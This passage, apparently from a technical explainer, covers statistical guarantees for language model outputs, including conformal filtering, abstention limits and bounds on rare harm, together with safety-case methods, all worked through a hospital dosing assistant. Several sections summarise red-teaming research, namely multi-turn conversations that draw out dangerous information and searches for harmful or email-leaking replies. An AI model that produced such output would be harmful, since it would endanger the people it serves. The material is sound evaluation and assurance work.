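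The guarantee also assumes that the claims stay the same after filtering. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to join the surviving claims into readable text, and their proof requires that this step neither adds nor removes a claim. A hospital could avoid this assumption by showing the surviving claims as a list.

### Four promises that are easy to confuse

Several different statements could be summarised as "90% reliable". The table shows what each would allow over 100 replies.

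| Promise | A run of replies that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Every kept claim in a reply is true, with probability at least 90% | 90 replies are free of errors and 10 are false throughout |
| The expected share of false claims among those kept is at most 10% | Every reply has ten claims, one of them false |
| At least one candidate answer is correct, with probability at least 90% | 90 questions get the right dose together with three wrong ones |
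| This particular reply is right, with probability at least 90% | None: conformal methods do not promise this |

Conformal factuality, Mohri and Hashimoto's method, guarantees with a chosen probability that all the claims it keeps are true. Descriptions of the method can state a weaker guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, describes the aim as making each statement factually correct at a level such as 85%. But the formula that follows applies that probability to all of the statements being true together. If five claims were each true 85% of the time, independently of one another, all five would be true only 44% of the time.

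The promise about the expected share of false claims belongs to conformal risk control. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace "right or wrong" with a loss, which is any bounded number that measures how bad an output is. Let *L*ᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case *i* at threshold λ, and let *B* be the largest loss possible. The procedure picks the lowest λ for which

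(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The new case's loss is unknown, so the extra *B* assumes the largest possible loss. With 99 cases, α = 0.1 and losses between 0 and 1, the 99 losses may total at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a reply with any false claim and 0 otherwise, up to nine of the 99 replies may contain false claims, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest.

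The proof requires that the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The share of false claims violates this condition. In the five-claim reply, a threshold of 0.5 keeps all five claims, one of which is false. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes only the true claim about food, so the share of false claims rises from 20% to 25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with such losses the procedure can miss its target by an arbitrary amount. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The reply would then count as 25% false at a threshold of 0.5.

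That repair is conservative, and two papers examine alternatives. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares it with adjusting only the average loss across replies. This alternative is less conservative, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a relatively coarse bound that needs no assumption about the loss.

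Atabuzzaman and colleagues leave the share of false claims unmodified. Instead, they test every candidate threshold on 400 calibration images and accept a 10% chance that the whole procedure errs. Correcting for up to 20,000 candidates raises the nominal α of 0.10 to 0.170, so the guarantee is that at least 83% of kept claims are true in expectation. A description with no claims left counts as having no false ones, so the guarantee is not specific to released descriptions.

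The guarantee that every kept claim is true is more useful to a doctor who reads and acts on a whole reply. It also implies the guarantee on the average share of false claims at the same α, because a reply's share of false claims is 0 when all its claims are true and at most 1 otherwise. The reverse doesn't hold, because if one claim in ten is false in every reply, the guarantee on the average share is met at α = 0.1 but no reply is free of errors.

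The list of doses in the rank argument relies on the promise about candidates. This promise can be useful when somebody can pick the right candidate. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) consider this approach reasonable for some question-answering, but not for the varied, open-ended tasks that language models handle in practice. On the ward, a hurried prescriber would probably take the first dose on the list, and the guarantee would not cover how often that dose is right.

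The 90% is an average over questions, easy and hard, and over the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. It also includes replies from which the filter has deleted everything, because an empty reply contains no false claim. None of these methods therefore guarantees that a particular reply is probably right, and a doctor looking at a long reply to an unusual question can't read 90% as the chance that it is correct.

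Omissions do not count as errors either. If the filter deletes "check her blood clotting within a week", the reply may be less safe, but every remaining claim is still true. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to omissions in summaries. People mark the important sentences in 100 calibration documents, and a summary of a new document then keeps all of that document's important sentences, or a chosen fraction of them, with probability 1 − α. The guarantee covers sentences copied from the original, but it no longer applies if a language model then rewrites them to read more smoothly.

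### Rare patients

In statistics, a marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases, while a conditional guarantee holds for each kind of case. The 95% guarantee that was worthless to the dialysis patients was only marginal.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group separately, with its own threshold. The same proof applies within each group, but the labelling takes longer. Dialysis patients account for only 40 of every 1,000 questions, so the hospital would have to go through about 2,500 questions to collect 99 from them. Separate calibration is harder when groups overlap. An 85-year-old patient on dialysis belongs to two groups, so she has two thresholds and no rule for choosing between them.

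Cherian, Gibbs and Candès handle overlapping groups by replacing the single threshold with a formula. For the ward it might be

threshold = *b*₀ + *b*₁ (if on dialysis) + *b*₂ (if over 80).

Quantile regression fits the numbers *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂. It is a form of curve fitting that aims to leave a chosen share of the points below the curve, here 90% of the calibration replies' lowest safe thresholds. The fit also includes the new reply, with trial values in place of its unknown threshold, so that it is treated the same way as the calibration replies. In a version with some added randomness, the probability that a filtered reply is free of errors is then exactly 90% both among dialysis patients and among patients over 80. The guarantee doesn't extend to groups that the hospital left out of the formula.

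Cherian and colleagues tested this on biographies GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages. They grouped the people by how often their pages were viewed in one month, and counted a biography as acceptable if it had no more than three false claims. With Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold, the error rate varied with the popularity of the page and was substantially higher for people who probably appeared little in the model's training data. With the conditional method, the error rate stayed close to the target in every group. The method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

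For a dialysis patient, the equivalent would be a shorter reply, perhaps an empty one. Cherian and colleagues suggest lowering the promised probability instead of deleting more text. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting almost the entire reply, while a 63% guarantee allowed nearly all of it to stay.

The method sets the level for each question so that the reply should retain at least 70% of its claims. On a collection of medical questions, the levels ranged from 50% to 85%. They were also well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the replies issued at a level of 70% had no unsupported claims.

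Choosing a level for each reply comes closer to the guarantee people want, that this reply is probably right. But the level is still an average over replies with a similar level within the named groups, and a doctor who is told "63%" still has to decide whether to act on it. The medical results also depend on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compared each claim with a reference answer, and another language model wrote many of those answers.

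Better scores reduce the trade-off between length and reliability. In the same medical experiment, Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible. At a fixed level of 90%, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

### An unlucky calibration set

With 1,000 calibration cases, random variation in which cases are sampled typically shifts a hospital's actual coverage by up to two percentage points. The effect is larger with fewer cases.

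In the example with 99 cases, the actual coverage is the share of all future scores that lie at or below the 90th smallest calibration score. Picture every possible score placed on a line from 0 to 1 according to the share of future scores below it. The calibration scores are then 99 random points on this line, and the coverage is the position of the 90th. That position follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, a standard curve for random numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is

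√(90 × 10 / (100² × 101)) ≈ 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. The chance that the hospital's actual coverage is below 90% is about 46%, and the chance that it is below 85% is about 6%. Of every 17 hospitals that followed the procedure correctly, roughly one would have a coverage below 85% without knowing it.

Coverage varies more for small groups. With 19 labelled dialysis cases and a target of 95%, the rank rule sets the threshold at the largest of the 19 scores. Average coverage is still 95%, but this hospital has a 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, chance of coverage below 90% for its dialysis patients. Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments show the same instability. They repeatedly split each set of 50 replies in half, set the threshold on 25 and tested it on the other 25. The measured share of error-free replies had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the test halves were small.

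The hospital can cut the chance that its actual coverage is below 90% from 46% to under 3% by setting the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th. This turns the average guarantee into a risk bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, but the stricter threshold deletes more claims. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee of this kind, about the one predictor in use, for models that stand in for computationally demanding engineering simulations. For example, a designer may want to know the prediction error in one region of an aircraft's surface where there are only a few data points.

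A larger calibration set narrows the spread but gives no protection against distribution shift, a change in the cases the system meets.

### Chains of reasoning

Conformal factuality judges each claim by itself, which suits a biography better than a calculation. Suppose the assistant writes, "She weighs 132 pounds. That is 60 kg. Her limit is therefore 300 mg, so 280 mg is allowed." If the other sampled replies skip the conversion, the second sentence gets a low score and the filter drops it. The reply still counts as a success because the remaining claims are all true, but the reader can no longer see where the 300 mg came from. If a dropped step was false, later steps may depend on an error the reader can't see.

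*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stricter definition. A reply is coherently factual if a reader can deduce each claim from the question, the earlier claims and accepted background knowledge.

To enforce this, they have GPT-4o draw a graph showing which claims depend on which. For every threshold, the procedure removes the claims that are too risky and then any claim that depends on a removed one. In the ward's reply, deleting the conversion would also delete the limit and the conclusion. This produces a series of shorter versions of each calibration reply, and people judge which are coherently factual. The rank argument then gives a threshold at which a new reply's shortened version is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α.

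This lower bound needs only exchangeability and correct labels, so a poor graph does not by itself invalidate it. But a poor graph can make the filter delete more than necessary, and it can corrupt the labels, because the researchers saved effort by deriving many of them from the graph. They asked whether each claim would be true if the claims it depends on were true. On competition mathematics problems, they checked these labels against people's direct judgements of whole replies, and the guarantee held. On a second dataset of verbal reasoning problems, they had no direct judgements, and the results were somewhat off target.

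On the mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Filtering claims one by one, as Mohri and Hashimoto do, missed the target under the stricter definition. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried the method on biographies, GPT-4o's graphs were nonsensical and contained circular dependencies. It also struggled with long solutions.

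Coherent fragments were a better starting point for a second attempt than fragments filtered claim by claim. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave both kinds back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The original error rate was 28%. At α = 0.05, it fell to 10% with coherent fragments but only to 26% with the others. The guarantee does not cover these completed solutions, since the model has added new text.

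Coherent reasoning can also stop before it reaches an answer. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free filtered solutions contained the correct final answer. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to physics, with a system that generates a replacement for any step found to violate a physical law. The paper reports 91.7% scientific validity at α = 0.10, but the system correctly answered only 50.1% of the questions in a physics benchmark. The comparison with GPT-4 is hard to interpret because the paper gives GPT-4 two different scores on that benchmark, 43.5% and 45.8%.

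Stricter targets remove many more claims. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, had GPT-5-mini solve 202 competition problems, with an average of 7.3 claims per solution. At a coverage target of 97%, the scoring method from Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept 0.73 claims per solution, or about 10%. Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a replacement score by simulating the whole calibration and filtering process. Their score kept 1.76 claims, or about 24%, and measured coverage was within half a percentage point of the target.

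One problem shows where the gain comes from. All 12 claims in the solution were true, but it used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model rarely used them when it solved the problem again, so key steps got a frequency score of zero. At a target of 94%, the older method deleted all 12 claims. The trained score, which also used each claim's position in the chain and its links to other claims, kept nine. On a second dataset with shorter chains of reasoning, the advantage was smaller, and at some targets the older scoring kept more claims.

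Even with the trained score, the filter deleted every claim in every solution at the strictest targets, 98% and 99%. GPT-5-mini had solved 81% of the problems without any error, which left few faulty solutions for estimating a threshold.

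## When a statistical guarantee is out of reach

More labelled solutions might have made those strictest targets achievable. But however good the score and the statistics are, the model may still be wrong too often to meet the target, or the harm may be too rare to measure.

### The minimum abstention rate

Suppose a model is wrong 24% of the time when it answers everything, and its users want at most 10% of the released answers to be wrong. Without changing the model, they can meet that limit only by withholding answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates the smallest share they must withhold.

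Let μ be the base risk (the average loss when the system answers everything), α the target, *M* the largest possible loss and *a* the share of answers withheld. By the law of total expectation, the average over all cases is the weighted average of two groups, the released answers and the withheld ones. If the system meets its target, the released answers have an average loss of at most α. The withheld answers have an average loss of at most *M*. Therefore

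μ ≤ α(1 − *a*) + *Ma*,

which rearranges to

*a* ≥ (μ − α) / (*M* − α).

With μ = 0.24, α = 0.10 and *M* = 1, the minimum share of answers to withhold is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. In 1,000 cases the model makes 240 errors. Withholding 156 wrong answers leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, just under 10%. Withholding only 155 would leave the error rate just above 10%.

The derivation does not depend on how the system chooses which answers to withhold, so the minimum applies even to a system that could identify every wrong answer. Counting withheld answers as correct, as conformal factuality does with empty replies, would lower the minimum only slightly, to 14%.

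Real systems have to withhold more than the minimum, because their scores don't rank all the wrong answers last. On the task of finding names in news articles, a random score would leave 24% of the released answers wrong, however many the system withheld. The best general-purpose score in Kotte's experiments was self-consistency, the share of ten repeated samples that match the model's main answer. It ranked a good output above a bad one about 82% of the time on a question-answering dataset and 71% of the time on the name-finding task. Chance would give 50%, and several other scores were close to that. Combining scores in a trained formula certified nothing beyond what the best single score did.

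Partial errors can also raise the abstention rate. If every output had a loss of exactly 0.24, no selection of outputs could bring the average loss down to 0.10. The formula gives the same result, since *M* would be 0.24 and the minimum abstention rate would be 100%.

The users must also estimate the base risk from a sample. With 1,000 labelled cases and δ = 0.1, Kotte's correction for sampling error subtracts 4.3 percentage points, so an observed base risk of 24% establishes a minimum of about 11.3%.

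### 716 attempts at certification

Kotte then tested how often certification succeeds in practice, using six open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The eight datasets covered finding names in text, answering factual questions, multiple-choice exams and filling in structured records. Combining these models and datasets with up to six scores and four targets for average loss, from 5% to 20%, gave 716 configurations. In each, the procedure looked for a score threshold above which it could prove, with δ = 0.1, that the released answers met the target.

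Kotte compared three ways to prove this. Hoeffding's bound uses only the number of cases and the range of possible losses. It is conservative, and after 150 released answers without an error it still allows an error rate of 10%. Bernstein's bound also uses the variance of the losses, and is usually tighter when they vary little. The third method treats the calibration cases as a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money and bets on each case that the loss will be below α. If the true average loss were α or higher, the bets would break even on average at best, and the chance of ever reaching ten units would be at most 10%. Reaching ten units therefore certifies the threshold at δ = 0.1.

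| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Of the 88 with low variance | Of the 628 with high variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

No certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data in this run. In four more runs with different data splits, only one did.

A better bound raised the number of successes from 51 to 80, but even the best one failed in almost nine configurations out of ten. The main reason was the base risk. For filling in records, it averaged 3%, below all four targets. For the other tasks it was usually far above them, as these results for the smallest and largest models show:

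| Task | Base risk, 3 billion parameters | Minimum abstention at α = 10% | Base risk, 72 billion parameters | Minimum abstention at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news articles | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
| Trivia questions | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| Questions typed into Google | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Humanities exams | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |
| Filling in records | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

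A guarantee is still possible when the base risk is above the target. Kotte counts 35 such certified cases, all of which withheld at least the minimum. Loosening the target to a permitted loss of 40% raised the share of certified configurations to 28% for finding names, 19% for exams and 13% for factual questions. Kotte considers such targets useful for triage, but a hospital ward could hardly accept them for drug doses.

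These are small and mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, far behind today's best, so their base risks are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. The formula still applies to better models. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a 10% target requires no abstention, although users still need enough labelled cases to show that the model meets the target. But a hospital with such a model would probably want a stricter target. With a 1% target, the minimum abstention rate is 0.04/0.99, or about 4%.

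### When failures are too rare to count

As models improve, measuring their failures gets harder. The pharmacist's bound of 5% after 59 answers without an error extends to any number of trials. If the failure rate is *r*, the probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound,

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | As a fraction |
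|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 1 in 34 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 1 in 167 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million |

One failure in 500 trials would raise that bound from 0.60% to about 0.95%. The trials must also be independent, so 100 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 100 separate questions.

Safety-critical engineering often requires lower failure rates than a few hundred trials can support. Industrial protection systems have four safety integrity levels. For functions that have to act at most once a year, Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists limits from one dangerous failure in 10 demands at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4. A run of 500 trials without a failure supports a rate within the level 2 limit of one in 100. Level 4 would take about 30,000 such trials.

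Aviation is stricter and measures risk by time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a calculation of the average probability of failure per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the usual target comes from the principle that all the systems of an aircraft together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each one may occur at most once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

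A rate per answer and a rate per hour are not directly comparable, since a busy assistant may give hundreds of answers in an hour. At 1,000 questions a day, a failure rate of one in a million means one failure every 1,000 days on average. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to collect questions for more than eight years, and it would probably have replaced the model long before then. Checking the answers at one minute each would take a pharmacist 50,000 hours.

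Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to rare harm in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They predict how many times a model can answer the same prompt before its first unsafe reply. Many prompts produce no unsafe reply within the testing budget, just as some patients are still alive when a clinical trial ends, so the researchers use methods from survival analysis. For a new prompt, the method gives a lower bound on how many replies it will take to get an unsafe one, and this bound should hold with a chosen probability, here 90%.

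Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million replies with a one-billion-parameter model, but their method capped its predictions below 2,400 replies per prompt, so it could not have shown that a prompt leads to harm only once in a million replies. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, and they warn that it may not hold for a group of prompts selected because their predictions are especially high.

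### Bounds on harmful output

Tests for harmful output often find some failures, so they need a bound that works for any count, such as the Clopper-Pearson interval from 1934. Suppose *x* of *n* independent trials fail. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which *x* or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more would. Whatever the true rate is, the interval contains it in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

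With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). The upper limit is higher than the zero-failure bound above because half of the interval's 5% error is allocated to the lower limit. For 50 trials without a failure, it is 7.1% instead of 5.8%.

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies this interval to conversations in which a user works towards dangerous information over several turns. The researchers' system, C3LLM, defines probability distributions over sequences of questions. One distribution picks questions at random, another follows chains of related questions, and a third adapts when the model refuses. The researchers drew 50 conversations for each scenario and distribution, and had GPT-4o judge whether each conversation contained a catastrophic reply.

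The worst median result had a lower limit above 70%, which is strong evidence of a problem. The best median interval ran from 0 to 7.1%, based on 50 conversations without a catastrophic reply. This doesn't show that the model is safe, since a rate of one conversation in 15 is still compatible with the data. The interval also holds only for the chosen distribution of conversations and for GPT-4o's judgement of harm. A real attacker can use questions that this distribution never produces.

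When harm is rare, the lower limit on its rate is usually zero, which is no use to a developer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) raise this limit by searching for harmful replies instead of waiting for them to turn up. A language model answers a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the exact probability of that reply. The search extends the partial replies that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. The true rate of harmful replies to that prompt is at least this sum, with no statistical uncertainty.

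In their experiments on individual prompts, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limits on the rate of harmful replies ranged from about 4% to 28%. The limits were this high because the testing budget was only 1,000 tokens. Twelve harmless replies, for instance, would give a limit of 26%. The search found harmful replies to most of the prompts, but its largest lower bound on the rate was about 1 in 750,000. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of tens of thousands, and the true rate could be anywhere between them.

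The small lower bound includes only the harm that the search found, so it can't be used as an upper bound. A value near zero may mean that the model rarely produces harm or that the search missed harmful replies. The search can show that a model produces harmful replies, and developers can train on those examples, but it can't show that the branches it didn't explore are safe.

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calculates a true ceiling on the harm rate for a single prompt. It sorts the probability of all possible replies into three parts: finished replies that obey a safety rule, beginnings that have already broken it, and everything still unresolved. The harm rate is at least the second part and at most the sum of the second and third. The unresolved part shrinks as the search continues. The method needs the model's full token probabilities and a program that can check the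 rule as the text grows. The main experiments capped replies at 16 to 48 tokens, which is shorter than many of the ward assistant's answers.

Suresh and colleagues call the lower end of this range "certified risk", and it can make a model look safer than it is. In a test for leaked email addresses, they certified a risk of at least 10% on 9% of the prompts for Llama 3.2 3B and on 53% to 69% for the other eleven models. But the search for Llama 3.2 3B used almost its entire budget without settling the question, and they suggest that a tighter calculation would probably reveal more risk. A developer who ranked models by certified risk could therefore choose the model that was hardest to search.

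### What a developer can do

The most direct way to lower a high base risk is to use a better model. In Kotte's experiments, the average base risk of three models from one family fell from 49% to 36% as their size rose from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter model could be certified for finding names at a target of 25%, and at 30% it didn't have to withhold anything. The developer has to measure the base risk again if the cases change, because most of Kotte's thresholds missed their targets on new datasets. However, three million clean trials support the same bound on rare harm for a good model as for a bad one, although the good model is more likely to complete them without a failure.

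Narrowing the task can lower the base risk without a new model. Suppose the ward's assistant gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong: 16 of the 800 about dose limits and 64 of the 200 about symptoms and interactions. The base risk is 8% overall but only 2% for dose limits. If the hospital wants at most 3% of released answers to be wrong, it can restrict the assistant to dose limits. The assistant would then refuse 200 questions, 136 of which it would have answered correctly. A score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would meet the target by withholding only 52 answers, but no such score exists. Restricting the task also lets staff know in advance which questions to take to a pharmacist.

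Withholding more answers is worthwhile if somebody else can answer the questions. Kotte suggests setting the target to the harm from a withheld answer divided by the harm from an error. If an error does 100 times as much harm as a referral to the pharmacist, the target should be 1%. With a base risk of 8%, the assistant would have to refer at least 7% of questions, and probably many more. A hospital that can't staff those referrals would need a better model or a narrower task.

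When a rule is written down, a verifier can remove the need to estimate how often the model breaks it. A gate that enforces the 300 mg limit blocks an order for 320 mg whether the model writes one every day or once in a million orders. Testing the model could not rule out that order as firmly, however many trials it passed. The hospital still has to find out how often the gate receives a wrong weight or an outdated rule.

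## How a safety case argues from evidence

In a safety case, each condition that the gate depends on, such as a correct weight, becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. Writing these claims down shows the hospital what else must be true before it can draw any conclusion about the ward from a verdict or a percentage.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "every order passes the gate". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test report, a proof or a log. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or smaller claims to a larger one. The context is the setting in which the claim should hold, here the ward, the edition of the formulary and the version of the model. An assumption is a claim that the writers take as true without support. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence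 for it or a step in the reasoning that connects them.

Safety engineers usually draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top. Many use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws on Tim Kelly's doctoral work at the University of York. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, publishes the rules for GSN, most recently in version 3 of its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The main alternative is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

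| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (a rectangle) | Claim |
| Argument | Strategy (a parallelogram) | Argument |
| Evidence | Solution (a circle) | Evidence |
| Reason why a step is legitimate | Justification | Side-claim |
| Claim without support | Assumption | Assumption |

CAE restricts arguments to five standard forms, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a report for Britain's defence laboratory. A writer can split a claim into parts, replace it with a claim about something equivalent, make a vague claim precise, calculate or prove a value, or support a claim directly with evidence. Each step needs a side-claim that explains why it works. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side-claims out of their diagrams to save space, but say that a real safety case must state them.

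### A small case for the ward

The hospital's main claim might be that the risk of the assistant causing an overdose on the adult day ward is controlled. An overdose could start with an order the assistant drafts or a reply a doctor acts on, so the case has two branches.

| | Orders | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No drafted order above the patient's limit reaches the pharmacy | For at least 95% of questions, everything left in the reply is true |
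| Evidence | A certificate for each order, showing that the dose passed the check | A threshold set on 1,000 past questions with pharmacists' labels |
| Side-claims | The rules are right. The patient's record is right. Every order passes the gate. | New questions resemble the calibration set. The labels are right. Staff see the filtered reply unchanged. |

A pharmacist's review of the formulas and the formulary, and a check for recent updates, would support the claim "the rules are right". To check that every order passes the gate, the hospital would have to compare the certificates with the pharmacy's records, because an order that bypassed the gate has no certificate. If the pharmacy received 4,000 of the assistant's orders and the hospital holds 3,988 certificates, at least 12 orders bypassed the gate.

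The argument in the other branch depends mostly on the mix of questions users ask. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases its safety argument on an operational profile, a description of how people will use the system, because reliability depends on that use. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of questions about dose limits wrong and 32% of those about symptoms and interactions. If questions about symptoms and interactions rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 8% to 14%, even though the assistant is as accurate as before on each kind of question.

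Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to put a number on cases outside the intended setting. Their example is a car's stop-sign detector, which may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. The test images come from Germany, but the car may cross into France, or the signs may change. Nobody can test everything that might happen outside the intended setting, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector fails every time there. If *b* is the bound from testing and *u* is the share of cases outside the setting, the overall failure rate is at most

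*b*(1 − *u*) + *u*.

With *u* = 0.05%, the detector must achieve about 0.15% in testing to meet the 0.2% target. Suppose that on the ward, at most 5% of replies to familiar kinds of question contain a false statement, and 2% of questions are of unfamiliar kinds. The hospital can then claim that at most 6.9% of all replies contain a false statement.

That does not yet establish the main claim, because a false statement in one reply out of 20 could cause an overdose if nobody notices it. The case also needs a claim about how staff catch such errors. Writers can easily miss a step like this. Feakins and colleagues found that a published template for AI safety cases gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument linking the two.

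### Assurance 2.0

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) supplied an argument for the same claim, with invented details. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building an argument and then systematically trying to break it.

The writers first make each step as deductive as possible, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. In Barrett and colleagues' example, a developer claims that it will detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. These stages total seven days, but the conclusion follows only with a side-claim that no time passes between them.

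Evidence can't support a claim deductively in this way. A successful shutdown drill makes it likely, but not certain, that a real shutdown would take one day. The writers therefore weigh each piece of evidence by how much it changes their confidence in the claim. If the chief pharmacist was already 95% sure that every order passes the gate, and a log raises this to 96%, the log adds little support.

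Next, the writers and outside reviewers look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The pharmacy might find an order for 560 mg for a patient whose limit is 300 mg.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The pharmacists might have labelled the calibration replies in a hurry.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. All 1,000 calibration questions might come from day shifts, while the claim also covers nights.

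The writers record each defeater with their answer to it. Until they refute it, the claim it attacks and every claim above that one in the tree count as unsupported. Suppose the hospital had written "wrong dose" instead of "overdose" in its main claim. A reviewer could point out that the gate would accept an order for 28 mg where the doctor meant 280, because 28 is below the limit. The hospital would then have to add a rule for minimum doses or narrow its claim.

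Assurance 2.0 allows minor doubts to remain after this search if somebody assesses the risk and accepts it. Barrett and colleagues found this hard to apply to advanced AI. The developer in their study relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee new types of attack. If a doubt remains about whether the monitoring is fast enough, somebody has to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody can describe. Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for doing that.

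### Probability in the claim and confidence in the argument

The ward's side-claim "the patient's record is right" is almost certainly false, because over thousands of admissions someone will enter a wrong weight. The hospital can instead claim that at most one recorded weight in 1,000 is wrong enough to change a verdict. The claim about orders then has to allow for the same exceptions. The hospital's confidence in the revised claim is separate from the error rate stated in it. After a hurried audit, the hospital might be only 80% sure that the claim is true.

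Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to a weather forecaster's track record. If the forecaster predicts sun and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% is the reliability of the forecasts, not a property of the weather. A developer can be more confident in a safety claim if the claim allows for some probability of harm. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that deserves little confidence, while "the probability of serious harm is at most *Z*%" is weaker but easier to support.

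In a risk bound, ε is a probability inside the claim. δ concerns confidence in the claim, but it covers only the risk of an unlucky sample. Kläs and colleagues ask for 99.99% confidence in their detector's failure rate, so with 100,000 test images the detector must miss fewer than 149 stop signs. If people labelled the images badly or took them in the wrong places, the detector could pass this test and still exceed its target failure rate. The test alone therefore doesn't justify 99.99% confidence in the claim.

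Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 2021 that the confidence level of a conformal method is "confidence in the algorithm rather than in the prediction". Some conformal methods nevertheless report a single answer with its own confidence, defined as the highest coverage level at which the prediction set contains only that answer.

This number can be very high for an input unlike anything in the calibration set. Suppose a doctor asks about a drug that none of 99 calibration cases mention. The most plausible dose scores worse than 97 of the 99 correct answers, and all other doses score worse than all 99. At 99% coverage, the set contains only the most plausible dose, so the method reports that dose with 99% confidence even though it is also a poor fit. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an additional measure, credibility, that would be low here and could serve as a warning.

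### Why seven components need 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. The conclusion of their seven-day argument follows only if all seven of its components hold: three claims with evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays that joins them.

Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the confidence in each of *n* components. The sum-of-doubts method gives a lower bound on the overall confidence,

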